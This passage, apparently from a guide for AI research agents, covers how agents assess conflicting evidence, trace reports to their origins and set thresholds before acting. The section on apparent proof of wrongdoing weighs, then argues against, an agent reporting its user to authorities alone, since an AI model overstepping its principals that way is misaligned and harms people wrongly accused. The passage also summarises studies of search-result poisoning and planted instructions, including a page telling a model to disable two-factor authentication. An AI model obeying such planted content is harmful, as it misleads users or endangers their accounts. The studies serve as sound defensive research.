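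The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (autumn 2026) tested language models with questions chosen because only Kremlin-aligned sites covered the subject. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of their Russian-language answers, 9.8% of their English ones and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. Only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids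 can't explain them. According to Euronews (2026), the research project Policy Genome also found that the language of a question affects how likely the answer is to contain propaganda.

These results conflict less than the percentages suggest, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues counted citations in answers that were generally factual, whereas the Global Disinformation Index counted contested claims in answers to questions designed to draw them out. Data voids probably explain many of the repeated false claims, and how assistants search in each language probably explains much of their citing of state media. An agent can reduce both problems by searching in several languages and treating a lack of other coverage as a warning.

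Blocking known sites is only a partial remedy. When the Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites appeared in 1 of 34 answers instead of 30. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). This may be because other pages carried the same claims, but the sample is too small to say.

A single fabricated recording can also produce apparent agreement between AI systems. On 20 October 2026 someone posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the US Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that by the next morning Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot had all repeated the accusation. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it. A user who asked all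 three would have received matching answers that originated with the same video.

### Tracing reports to their origins

An agent can look for a common origin by comparing the reports and tracing each one as far back as possible. No single check is enough, because a careful forger can defeat most checks individually.

1. Shared wording. The agent searches for a distinctive sentence from each report and for unusual terms or awkward translations that recur. Lawfare describes how specific terms spread across fringe sites until AI systems that summarised those sites reinforced the story. A language model can reword an article in seconds, so different wording is only weak evidence of independence.
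2. Shared errors. Two accurate reports may match because both describe the same event, but the event can't explain why both make the same mistake. Suppose an independent reporter would misspell the school's name in a particular way 1% of the time, and someone copying a misspelled report would nearly always repeat it. A shared misspelling then has a likelihood ratio of about 100 in favour of copying, which raises a 5% suspicion to 84%.
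3. Common citations. The agent follows every link and attribution until it reaches a document, a named person or a dead end. It shouldn't assume that a report without citations is original. In a test of five models by the think tank Demos, 31% of answers used a sanctioned Russian outlet's claims without saying where they came from, as Сизов reports.
4. Publication order. The agent sorts the reports by time, using archived copies where it can, and looks at what each later one adds. A report can't have copied something published after it, though both may have used an earlier source. Many similar articles within a few minutes suggest automatic republishing.
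5. Ownership. Company records, website registrations and shared accounts may connect sites that look separate. The French agency Viginum found that one IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea ran the Pravda sites, according to Danshyna, in *Don’t ask ChatGPT*. *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites* (2023) describes two other propaganda sites with both reused articles and connected hosting. Shared hosting alone proves little, since unrelated websites often use the same large provider.
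6. Direct access. The agent asks who saw the event, filmed it, measured it or handled the original document. Everyone else is passing on what one of those people supplied.

The agent then groups the reports by origin and counts the groups. Claude Sonnet 5 did this well when the Global Disinformation Index asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It answered that every report it had found came from the Russian state outlets Sputnik and TASS, both citing Russia's Defence Ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. The reports therefore had a single origin, the ministry, which had an obvious interest in the answer. Mistral Large was asked the same question eight times, and its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to treating the capture as settled fact.

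Confirmation is strongest when the sources could not easily fail in the same way. In the school case, the same government could have controlled what an Iranian official said, what a resident said and what a photograph of missile fragments showed. A satellite image from a foreign company adds more because the government would not have controlled it. But the image might confirm only the damage, so the agent has to ask which part of the claim each source confirms.

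Two videos of a strike from different angles are stronger evidence if two unconnected people posted them, each before the other's video was public, and if the videos agree on details that neither person could have predicted, such as the changing shape of a smoke cloud. Two clips cut from the same original file count as one recording, even if they show different moments.

Often the agent can't trace reports to their origin, and it would be wrong to assume that they are either fully independent or all copied. Suppose the three websites that reported the cracked dam name no sources and show no signs of shared text or ownership. The agent might still put the chance of a common origin at 30%. The three reports together would then have a likelihood ratio of about 8, compared with 5 for one report and 125 for three independent ones. A photograph from an engineer at the dam could add more evidence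 than another ten articles.

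## Handling conflicting evidence during a long investigation

An agent that has graded its sources and traced their origins will often still have evidence that points in different directions. In a long investigation it has to keep track of that evidence over dozens or hundreds of steps, and a false item that gets past one check can influence everything that follows. Most research agents work through some version of these steps, and a false item can enter or survive at each one:

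1. Plan. The agent breaks the question into smaller ones, such as when the missile struck the school and which countries' forces use that type. If it starts from a false assumption, it may never look for the evidence that would correct it.
2. Search. It writes queries and receives lists of titles, short extracts and sometimes full pages. Planted pages usually enter here.
3. Read. It opens some of the results and decides what to use.
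4. Take notes. It condenses what it has read, because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. The source's name and any expressions of doubt can disappear.
5. Write. It composes the report, often from the notes alone.

The agent usually searches, reads and takes notes many times, so an early mistake can affect later searches. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how one supporting document can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds any counterevidence. Every citation in the finished report may then be accurate even though the evidence is one-sided.

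Accurate documents can also mislead an agent. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) tested agents by adding true information that answered a question similar to the agent's own. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and test, and in the worst case from 69.3% to 52.0%. The agents shifted towards the answer to the similar question, and sometimes a changed assumption redirected their later searches. An accurate report about a strike on a different school could have the same effect.

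### One false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested how well agents cope with a single false article among thousands of others. They used GPT-5 to generate four miniature internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. The laws, companies and events in them were invented, so models couldn't answer from memory. The researchers also dropped any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four tries, which left 587 questions.

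Six models could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds, with instructions to be sceptical and compare sources. Each model answered every question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with a false article at the top of its first search. The accurate articles were available in both conditions.

| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article on top |
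|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models searched only slightly more when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5 used its tools 6.45 times per question on average with ordinary results and 6.61 times with the false article. The models also stayed highly confident when they were wrong, so users could not have relied on their stated confidence to find the mistakes.

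One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. Four accurate articles put it at $2.5 million. The false article put it at $8.7 million, cited an invented study and described the true figure as a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read only the false article and gave its figure with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still answered $8.7 million. The description of the true figure as a common mistake may have contributed to this error, because an agent that accepts it can treat every accurate article as another example of the mistake.

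More searching didn't always help. GPT-5 made 162 tool calls in one attempt to put a series of regulatory events in order and still got the order wrong. On another question, o1 stopped too early. After ten tool calls, it declined to give a full answer because its data were incomplete, although several articles contained the information.

In a small check on 50 questions from one of the four worlds, people using the same search tool answered 98% correctly with ordinary results and 93% with the false article. Participants knew some articles might be false, and the same questions appeared in both conditions, so an earlier attempt may have helped them. The result is good evidence that the questions were answerable, but weak evidence of how far people outperform models in general.

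Newer models have since superseded all six of those tested, but the weakness hasn't disappeared. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested four newer models (Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5) on 90 questions. When a search returned a wrong answer, the models adopted it in 49% to 59% of cases. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted it in 33% to 40% of cases. The samples were small, and the results can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 18.2% because the studies were designed differently.

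### False conclusions in finished reports

A research agent that writes a long report has more opportunities to notice a false claim than one that gives a short answer, but also more opportunities to repeat it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this using a system called MisKnow-Agent, which generated a specific false conclusion and supporting documents for each of 100 research tasks. In one task, the false conclusion was that a chemistry program had a new feature that made simulations at least 17.3% more accurate.

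Five models with web search then checked each document, and the researchers kept only the 5,933 that all five classified as misleading. They also confirmed by hand that all 100 conclusions were false. They then added the documents to the search results of two open-source research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each system with three different models.

With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion, not counting those that only mentioned or refuted it. No report adopted it without a planted document.

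The three models running the research systems were among the five that had checked the documents, so they adopted conclusions from documents they had correctly labeled misleading when asked directly. A model checking a document has to decide whether it is true, while a research agent needs material for its answer and can use a relevant document without doing so.

Timing made a large difference. The average adoption rate was 40.5% when the planted documents appeared in the first search, 44.2% when they became available partway through the research, and 85.5% when they appeared at the end of the last set of search results, just before writing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that further research gives an agent opportunities to challenge or displace early false evidence. The late documents always appeared, whereas those introduced partway through appeared only if they matched a query, which may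 explain part of the difference between those two rates. It can't explain why the late rate was higher than the first-search rate, because the documents always appeared in the first search too. An agent that runs one last search to fill a hole in its draft is therefore particularly at risk.

Presentation also affected how often the same false conclusion was adopted. The average adoption rate was 61.0% for documents written like research papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing a paper to a little-known source instead of a prestigious institution lowered the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. A research paper's format is easy to imitate, so an agent should give it almost no weight until the agent has confirmed that the journal or institution published the paper.

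The design of the research system also affected the results, though not always because one system judged evidence better. WebThinker's average adoption rate was 55.0%, compared with 67.0% for DeerFlow. The difference was statistically significant with only one model, Intern-S1-Pro, where it arose mostly because WebThinker found a planted document in 72% of tasks, while DeerFlow found one in 94%. *SafeSearch* (2025) reports that reasoning models and deep research systems are generally more resilient to unreliable search results, so long investigations aren't necessarily more fragile than short ones.

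Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, which adopted 60–76% of the false conclusions without them, depending on the model. Prompting the agent to treat information as unverified until reliable evidence supported it lowered the range to 37–57%. Having a second agent check each claim in the finished report lowered it to 20–58%. With both defences, the lowest rate was 15%, but Intern-S1-Pro still adopted 62%, more than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the planted documents again and treat them as confirmation.

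### Search rank and the number of sources

Zhu and colleagues found that a planted document's position in the results hardly mattered. The adoption rate was 66.2% with the documents at the front of the list and 64.5% with them at the back. Chen and colleagues also found no significant effect of position in SearchGEO. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely too heavily on the top result, but they never placed the false article lower down, so it could have caused the collapse from any position.

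How agents receive documents could also account for the difference. In the *Synthetic Web* experiment, models saw titles and extracts and had to choose which articles to open, which could give the top result an advantage. SearchGEO included the page text in the results where it was available, so its agents could read that text without choosing a page to open. Models also differ in what they open. In *Lazy Grounding*, added extracts appeared in all 100 runs for both Tongyi Deep Research and Gemini, but Tongyi Deep Research opened at least one of the added documents in 74 runs and Gemini in two.

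The experiments disagree more clearly about the number of sources. In SearchGEO, adoption rose from 39% with one page to 77% with three that seemed to come from separate sources. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, it rose only from 54.7% with one document to 61.0% with three, then fell to 58.3% with five. Several differences in design could explain this:

- The SearchGEO pages looked like different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news outlet and a forum. Zhu and colleagues' documents all looked like research papers from prestigious institutions and repeated the same figures, so extra ones may have worked more like copies.
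- SearchGEO asked for recommendations, and an invented product had to compete with real ones. Agreement between reviewers is a natural reason to prefer one product. In the research tasks, a single document could supply a precise answer that no other page addressed.
- The SearchGEO comparison used only Gemini-3-Flash. When Zhu and colleagues tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, they also found a large increase, from 27% with one document to 54% with three.

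Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Until someone does, an agent shouldn't assume that skipping the top result or waiting for a second source will protect it.

### How an unchecked note can look like a fact

An agent's own notes can also mislead it. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a half-finished conversation, concludes that a customer has an enterprise plan, and saves that conclusion without checking it. Four days later, a new session searches the agent's memory and gets the note back with a record number and a timestamp, in the same format as a database lookup. The agent has no new evidence, but the guess now looks like a retrieved fact.

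The note may also have lost its original hedges. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that this can happen when an agent condenses its memory, and *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found it in all five models it tested. When the agents later made decisions, they relied on how confidently a note was worded, not on its source. In the school case, "Iran says the missile was American" could become "the missile was American", and in a later session the agent would have no reason to check who had said so.

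Bronder tested whether the type of message that carries a claim affects how readily a model accepts it. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code of an invented item or abstain. In the first study, a memory record containing a false code arrived as a tool result, the kind of message a model receives after a search or lookup. The model gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials. When the code appeared in one of the assistant's earlier messages, the model gave it in none of the 22 trials that could be scored. A second study found a smaller difference in the same direction, 7 of 24 trials against 0 of 24.

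These results seemed to show that models give tool results more authority than ordinary text, so Bronder designed a third study to challenge that explanation. In the instructions, Bronder told the model to expect two records, then sent both in the same message, one as a tool result and the other as plain text. The model gave the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in 60 of 60 when the plain text did. The prediction that the tool result would be more persuasive therefore failed. The model had no evidence that either record was false, so it may have been following the instructions.

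Marking the record as "unchecked" didn't clearly reduce false answers. In the first study, a version with that label and nine other added fields produced 15 false answers in 24 trials, compared with 14 without these additions. When the record was true, correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12 with the additions. The labelled version therefore increased unwarranted doubt, but the numbers are small, and the label's effect can't be separated from that of the other changes.

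A tool for checking the answer worked much better. In a separate run, Claude Opus 5 used the tool in all 144 trials. It gave no false codes in the 96 trials where the record was wrong and answered correctly in all 48 where the record was right. These were ideal conditions, because the tool was free and always accurate and the instructions invited the model to use it. Bronder tested only one model on one artificial task, so the studies can't show how often memory misleads agents in real work.

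### Rules for keeping provenance in notes

A useful note has to tell a later session what the agent found, where it found it and how far it had checked. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record their evidence, recommends storing the type of source, the time, the author of the note, the supporting evidence, any changes made in summarising it, the level of confidence and the history of updates. The following rules put this into practice:

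- Keep the source's exact words and a saved copy of the page or file. A summary can't show what the agent left out.
- Separate what the agent observed, what a source stated, what the agent inferred and what it later revised. "The video shows a missile hitting a building" is an observation. "Iran's government says the missile was American" records a statement, and "the missile was probably American" is an inference that should link to the evidence for it.
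- Write the doubt into the sentence. *Manufactured Confidence* found that models ignored separate warning labels, and that telling them to distrust their memory only made them avoid deciding. It recommends preserving the original level of certainty when the agent first records the claim.
- Record which reports share an origin, so that a later session doesn't count one statement from a ministry as ten.
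- Never count an old note as confirmation of the source it came from. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) applies the same rule when it audits agents' memories.
- Link each conclusion to the notes it rests on. If the agent learns that a columnist doesn't exist, it can then find and reconsider every conclusion that depended on that columnist's word.

A note with an incomplete citation may still be true. *Memory Is a Derivation* searches the material an agent saw before it wrote a note, because the listed sources may cover only part of the evidence. An agent should do the same before deleting a poorly sourced note, or it may discard a sound finding.

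### Analysis of competing hypotheses

An agent that has recorded conflicting evidence in its notes still needs a way to weigh it. Intelligence analysts often use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. They list the possible explanations, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop analysts from choosing a favourite early and then collecting support for it.

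Analysts traditionally mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. An agent can instead estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if each explanation were true. The table gives illustrative estimates for the findings on the Iranian video under four explanations.

| | Genuine, as described | Genuine, but a different strike | Real footage with the missile added | Complete fabrication |
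|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| The video shows a missile hitting a building | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No copy from before the strike turns up | 95% | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| A later satellite image shows the same collapsed corner | 90% | 2% | 90% | 5% |
| Probability after all three findings | 82% | 0.3% | 16% | 2% |

To get the bottom row, the agent multiplies the figures in each column and scales the results to add up to 100%. This assumes the findings are independent under each explanation. The picture of a missile makes no difference, however vivid it is, because it fits every explanation equally well. The satellite image nearly rules out a different strike but can't distinguish genuine footage from real footage with a missile added. The agent should therefore look next for the original file or a copy of the clip without the missile.

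Tests of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on people have mostly been disappointing. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, an early test, found that participants judged new evidence partly by what they already believed. ACH reduced this bias, but only among people without professional analysis experience. In 2019 Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived.

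*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with untrained colleagues. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probabilities were less coherent and slightly less accurate. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up correctly, then combining them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. Combining answers from copies of one model would probably help less, since the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

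Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not. Those who used it skipped some steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have increased inconsistency and error. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to an agent's situation, and found no advantage to ACH. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, also found no benefit among 191 law students assessing a criminal case, but students in both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so the method had little bias to correct.

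The table shows some of the method's weaknesses. With only "consistent" and "inconsistent" marks, genuine footage and footage with an added missile would tie, because the marks leave out the starting probabilities. Comparing evidence one item at a time also encourages analysts to overlook connections between items, such as two reports with the same origin. Using probabilities and grouping reports by origin addresses both problems, but these experiments didn't test that version.

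There is little evidence on whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helps AI models. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models a set of 12 analytic techniques, including ACH, and asked them to propose explanations for unresolved cases. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by nearly 60. Without the techniques, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings was about 360 points. The ratings measured the quality of the proposed explanations, not whether they were true, and the experiment didn't test ACH on its own. Some models worked out several plausible explanations but left most of them out of the final answer. The most useful part of ACH for an agent is probably the written list of competing explanations, provided the agent keeps the list until it writes its report.

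### A procedure for resolving conflicts

The following procedure combines these findings. Researchers have tested some of its parts, but not the whole.

1. Write down the rival explanations before searching for evidence, and keep them side by side in the notes. Include at least one on which the main recording is genuine and one on which it is misleading. Drop an explanation only when the notes contain a reason.
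2. Choose searches that could separate the leading explanations. In the penalty example, another article quoting $8.7 million would add little. The text of the law would settle the question, and a search for the study cited in the false article would show whether anyone else had heard of it.
3. Search again when sources conflict. Check first whether they are describing the same event, place and date, then trace each side to its origin. If a source dismisses all the others as mistaken, look for independent evidence of the mistake.
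4. Treat early conclusions as provisional. *DeepRewind* (2026) tested a system that holds back a conclusion until the evidence is strong enough, and returns to an earlier point if later evidence undermines it. With GPT-4o, it raised resistance to planted claims by an average of 29.5 percentage points. Across the models tested on ordinary research tasks, it also recovered slightly more of the correct findings, so it didn't work simply by making agents reject more.
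5. Treat any important document that arrives late as the start of another round of research. The agent should compare it with the rival explanations and look for independent support before adding it to the draft.
6. Recheck decisive claims before writing. Open the original source instead of relying on the note, and ask directly whether the claim is true and what supports it. A separate copy of the model can do this without seeing the draft. It should use different searches or a trusted database where possible, because the original search may return the same planted pages.

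An agent can't do all this for every sentence in a long report. To find the decisive claims, it can remove one claim at a time, along with everything that depends on it, and see whether the conclusion changes. In the table above, the probability that the video is genuine and as described drops from 82% to 57% without the satellite image, so the agent should recheck the image's date and location. Removing the observation that the video shows a missile hitting a building doesn't change the probability.

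## Deciding what to report and when to act

In the worked example, the agent ended with an 82% probability that the Iranian video is genuine and shows what Iran says it shows. That may be enough to justify more research, but it is too low to justify accusing a government of killing schoolchildren. The estimate should stay at 82% in both cases. An agent that lowers it because a mistake would be serious, or raises it because the user is in a hurry, misleads anyone who later uses the figure for a different decision. An agent should estimate the probability first and then use the stakes to decide what to do.

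### The threshold for acting

Suppose that acting on a claim gains B if the claim is true and loses C if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the claim is true, acting gains on average:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Doing nothing gains zero, so acting is better when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore:

p > C / (B + C)

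Suppose a bank's agent sees signs that a thief is using a customer's account. Freezing the account saves 10,000 if there is a thief and costs 2,000 in missed payments and lost business if there isn't. Freezing is therefore worthwhile if the probability of theft is above 2,000 / 12,000, or about 17%. If the agent estimates the probability at 30%, it should freeze the account, even though it thinks theft is unlikely. It should then tell the customer that the freeze is a precaution, because it hasn't established that anyone stole anything.

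Suppose a company's agent receives a voice message in which the finance director orders an irreversible payment. Paying today avoids a late fee of 500 if the message is genuine, but loses 50,000 if it is forged. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if the message is more than about 99% likely to be genuine (50,000 / 50,500). If the agent paid on messages that were 95% likely to be genuine, it would lose an average of 2,025 per message (475 gained, 2,500 lost).

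In the formula, C has to include the losses that often fall on people other than the user, such as a customer who can't pay rent. The agent may have only a range for p, but it can decide without narrowing that range if all of it lies on one side of the threshold. The estimate for the mayoral candidate's clip ran from 2% to 72%, so the agent couldn't use it to make a decision with a 17% threshold.

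A low threshold also helps forgers, because someone who wants to freeze a competitor's account needs only enough false evidence to raise p to 17%. The agent should account for this possibility when it estimates p, and its developers should watch for repeated reports against the same person.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the company's agent runs the voice message through a detector whose negative result has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 in favour of a genuine recording, the weaker figure used earlier. A negative result raises the probability that the message is genuine from 95% to 98%, still below the threshold. A positive result lowers it. The agent would refuse to pay either way, so the detector is useless on its own for this decision.

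A check that always gives the right answer is worth at most the smaller of two amounts. If the agent would otherwise do nothing, the check lets it gain B whenever the claim is true, which is worth p × B on average. If the agent would otherwise act, the check saves it C whenever the claim is false, which is worth (1 − p) × C on average.

For the voice message at 95%, a phone call is worth up to 475, far more than the 10 it costs in staff time. Even at 99.5%, when payment is allowed under the formula, the call is worth up to 250.

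Delay can cost more than the check itself. If the chance of theft is 30%, freezing the account immediately gains 1,600 on average (3,000 saved, 1,400 lost). If the agent waits an hour for the customer to answer, it avoids freezing honest customers' accounts, but a thief may empty the account in the meantime. Waiting gains 3,000 times the chance that the money will still be there, so it is better only if that chance is above 53%.

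A temporary hold does better than either. The agent can hold the account for an hour, contact the customer, and then release or freeze it. If the hold costs an honest customer 50, this gains 2,965 on average, before the cost of making contact. The probability of theft needed to justify a hold drops to about 0.5%, provided the customer's answer establishes whether there is a theft. At that threshold, the bank would inconvenience about 200 honest customers for each theft it stopped, so the 50 has to include every harm a hold can cause them, such as a declined card at a pharmacy.

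### Confirmation through a separate channel

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of them synthetic. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$26 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

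The employee sought confirmation but got it from the people who had sent the request. The extra faces on the call added no evidence, because the same forgers had supplied them all. Calling the chief financial officer's usual number before the first transfer would probably have stopped the fraud.

An agent should confirm a consequential request through a channel that the requester didn't supply:

1. Take the contact details from a record that existed before the request, such as a staff directory or a signed contract. The agent shouldn't reply to the message, follow its links or call a number it contains. A quick web search is risky too, because fraudsters publish false customer-service numbers.
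2. Use a different medium. If a thief controls the director's email account, a new email to the correct address will reach the thief.
3. Ask the person to state the amount and the recipient. A busy director who hears "Did you ask for a payment?" may say yes while thinking of another one.
4. Wait for an answer. Silence is not approval, and a demand for speed or secrecy is a reason to make the call.

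Suppose a genuine director would confirm the payment 98% of the time, and a forger could produce a false confirmation through the directory number once in 500 attempts. A confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 490, which raises the probability that the request is genuine from 95% to 99.99%. An agent that can't make calls can prepare the request and ask a person to make the call.

An agent can check a recording with its apparent source. If a clip carries a news agency's logo, the agent should find the agency's website independently and look for the clip there, or have the user call the agency's picture desk.

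### Models that act on what they distrust

The threshold is useful only if an agent acts on its judgment, and often it doesn't. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices from invented organisations, each paired with a genuine notice from the same organisation. Of the false notices, 79 were requests for passwords or payments and 117 were announcements of changes to schedules, places or procedures. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked it to do what the notice required, using simulated tools for payments, messages, web forms and calendars. The researchers counted an action as harmful when the model issued a complete tool call with the harmful content.

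The table shows how often each model carried out the requested action. "Distrusted" notices are those it had rated 3 or lower.

| Model | False, no rating requested | False, after rating | False and distrusted | False, after a warning | Genuine, after rating | Genuine, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
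| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Even a low probability that a notice is real can justify changing a calendar entry, because a mistaken change does little harm. Gemini-3.6-Flash partly followed this pattern. It refused every false request for passwords or money but carried out 48% of the false logistics notices, although it gave them an average rating of only 1.70. The other four models carried out 93% to 99% of the logistics notices, and their ratings weren't significantly related to what they did. The logistics figures may exaggerate the danger, because the models couldn't have checked some of the notices and the figures count compliance with a warning to the user the same as silent compliance.

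The user's wording affected the model's actions more than its doubts about a notice did. When users forwarded a notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, the rate of harmful actions fell to 54% of its earlier level. For notices the model distrusted, the rate fell from 67% to 27%, though legitimate actions declined by a similar proportion. By contrast, adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the average rating by almost a full point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

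Harmful actions rose by 15 points on average, and by 27 points for passwords and payments, when models were not asked to rate a message's credibility before acting. Developers can therefore gain some protection by requiring agents to write down such a rating first. Reminding models of their ratings also reduced harmful actions, by 16 points on average.

A simple warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. Messages that added examples of misleading text did no better. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, the warning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how many notices are false. If 1% of 10,000 notices are false, it prevents 22 harmful actions and blocks about 4,060 legitimate ones, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from a harmful action is more than about 185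 times the gain from a legitimate one. In the voice message example, the loss was 100 times the gain. The warning would be worthwhile in that example if 2% of notices were false, because the required ratio falls to about 91.

Training produced larger gains. Kanaan and colleagues trained two of the models to refuse false notices and carry out genuine ones, then tested them on 204 attacks adapted from fact-checked claims and fraudulent text messages. When the models rated each message first, harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 87% to 16% for Gemma-2-9B. But Gemma carried out 84% of genuine requests, down from 98% before training. Without the rating step, the rates of harmful actions were 71% for Llama and 44% for Gemma, and Llama's results varied widely between training runs.

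Four of the five models are small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so we can't infer much about the best current agents from these rates. The rates are still good evidence that a developer can't assume a model will act safely because it makes sceptical comments. A more dependable design puts the threshold in the software around the model, so the payment tool stays locked until someone confirms the request through a separate channel. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before the company's always-on agents act, as well as rules users can set for them.

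### Apparent proof of wrongdoing

Suppose a manufacturer asks an agent to sort old invoices. In the same folder, the agent finds emails and a voice recording in which a manager orders staff to falsify safety tests. The material could be genuine, planted by a rival or an angry colleague, or part of a training course or a test of the agent itself.

The threshold formula seems to favour telling the authorities. If a report would do ten times as much good when true as harm when false, the report needs only a 9% chance of being true to meet the threshold. Supporters of intervention can add that an employee who found such files might have a duty to report them, that the agent may be the only one to read them, and that a model that always defers to its user is useful for a cover-up.

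The strength of this case depends on two numbers that are easy to get wrong. The first is the probability that the material is what it seems. Suppose that in a million such jobs, agents find genuine proof of a serious crime 100 times and something that merely looks like it 1,900 times. Only 5% of the finds are genuine, and agents that reported them all would accuse 1,900 innocent people. The genuine share would fall further once forgers learned that planting a file could start an investigation. The second number is B, which is easy to overestimate because the formula compares acting with doing nothing, and the agent has better options than that. If telling the company's compliance office would achieve most of the same good, contacting the police would add only the rest.

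Developers' published guidance also discourages agents from intervening alone, for different reasons. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version), Claude should treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not as orders, and check consequential approvals against other evidence, especially before irreversible steps. The document generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, but for now Anthropic wants Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing. Anthropic accepts in principle that a model might report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options, but considers Claude's judgment not good enough, notes that mistakes could do great harm, and says society has no arrangements for such reports.

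OpenAI replaced its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use good judgment, within the limits of human intent and oversight, where instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and be truthful about their uncertainty.

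Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the order of authority among instructions essentially unchanged from the previous version. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three main categories of risk. A model should warn people who are making a mistake but leave the decision to them, and should flag any sign that someone has compromised human oversight. OpenAI also changed the duty to limit side effects from a fixed rule to a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this, though it may change little in practice.

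To guard against planted instructions, an earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) told models to ask for confirmation before taking any action with serious consequences when the origin of an instruction was unclear. For example, if a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company web page, and the page contains orders to disable two-factor authentication, the model should stop and ask. That version also barred models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, including through whistleblowing or vigilantism.

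OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. This objection would apply even to a model with excellent judgment, whereas most of Anthropic's reasons would weaken as models improve. Neither company's position solves the problem that a user may be the wrongdoer.

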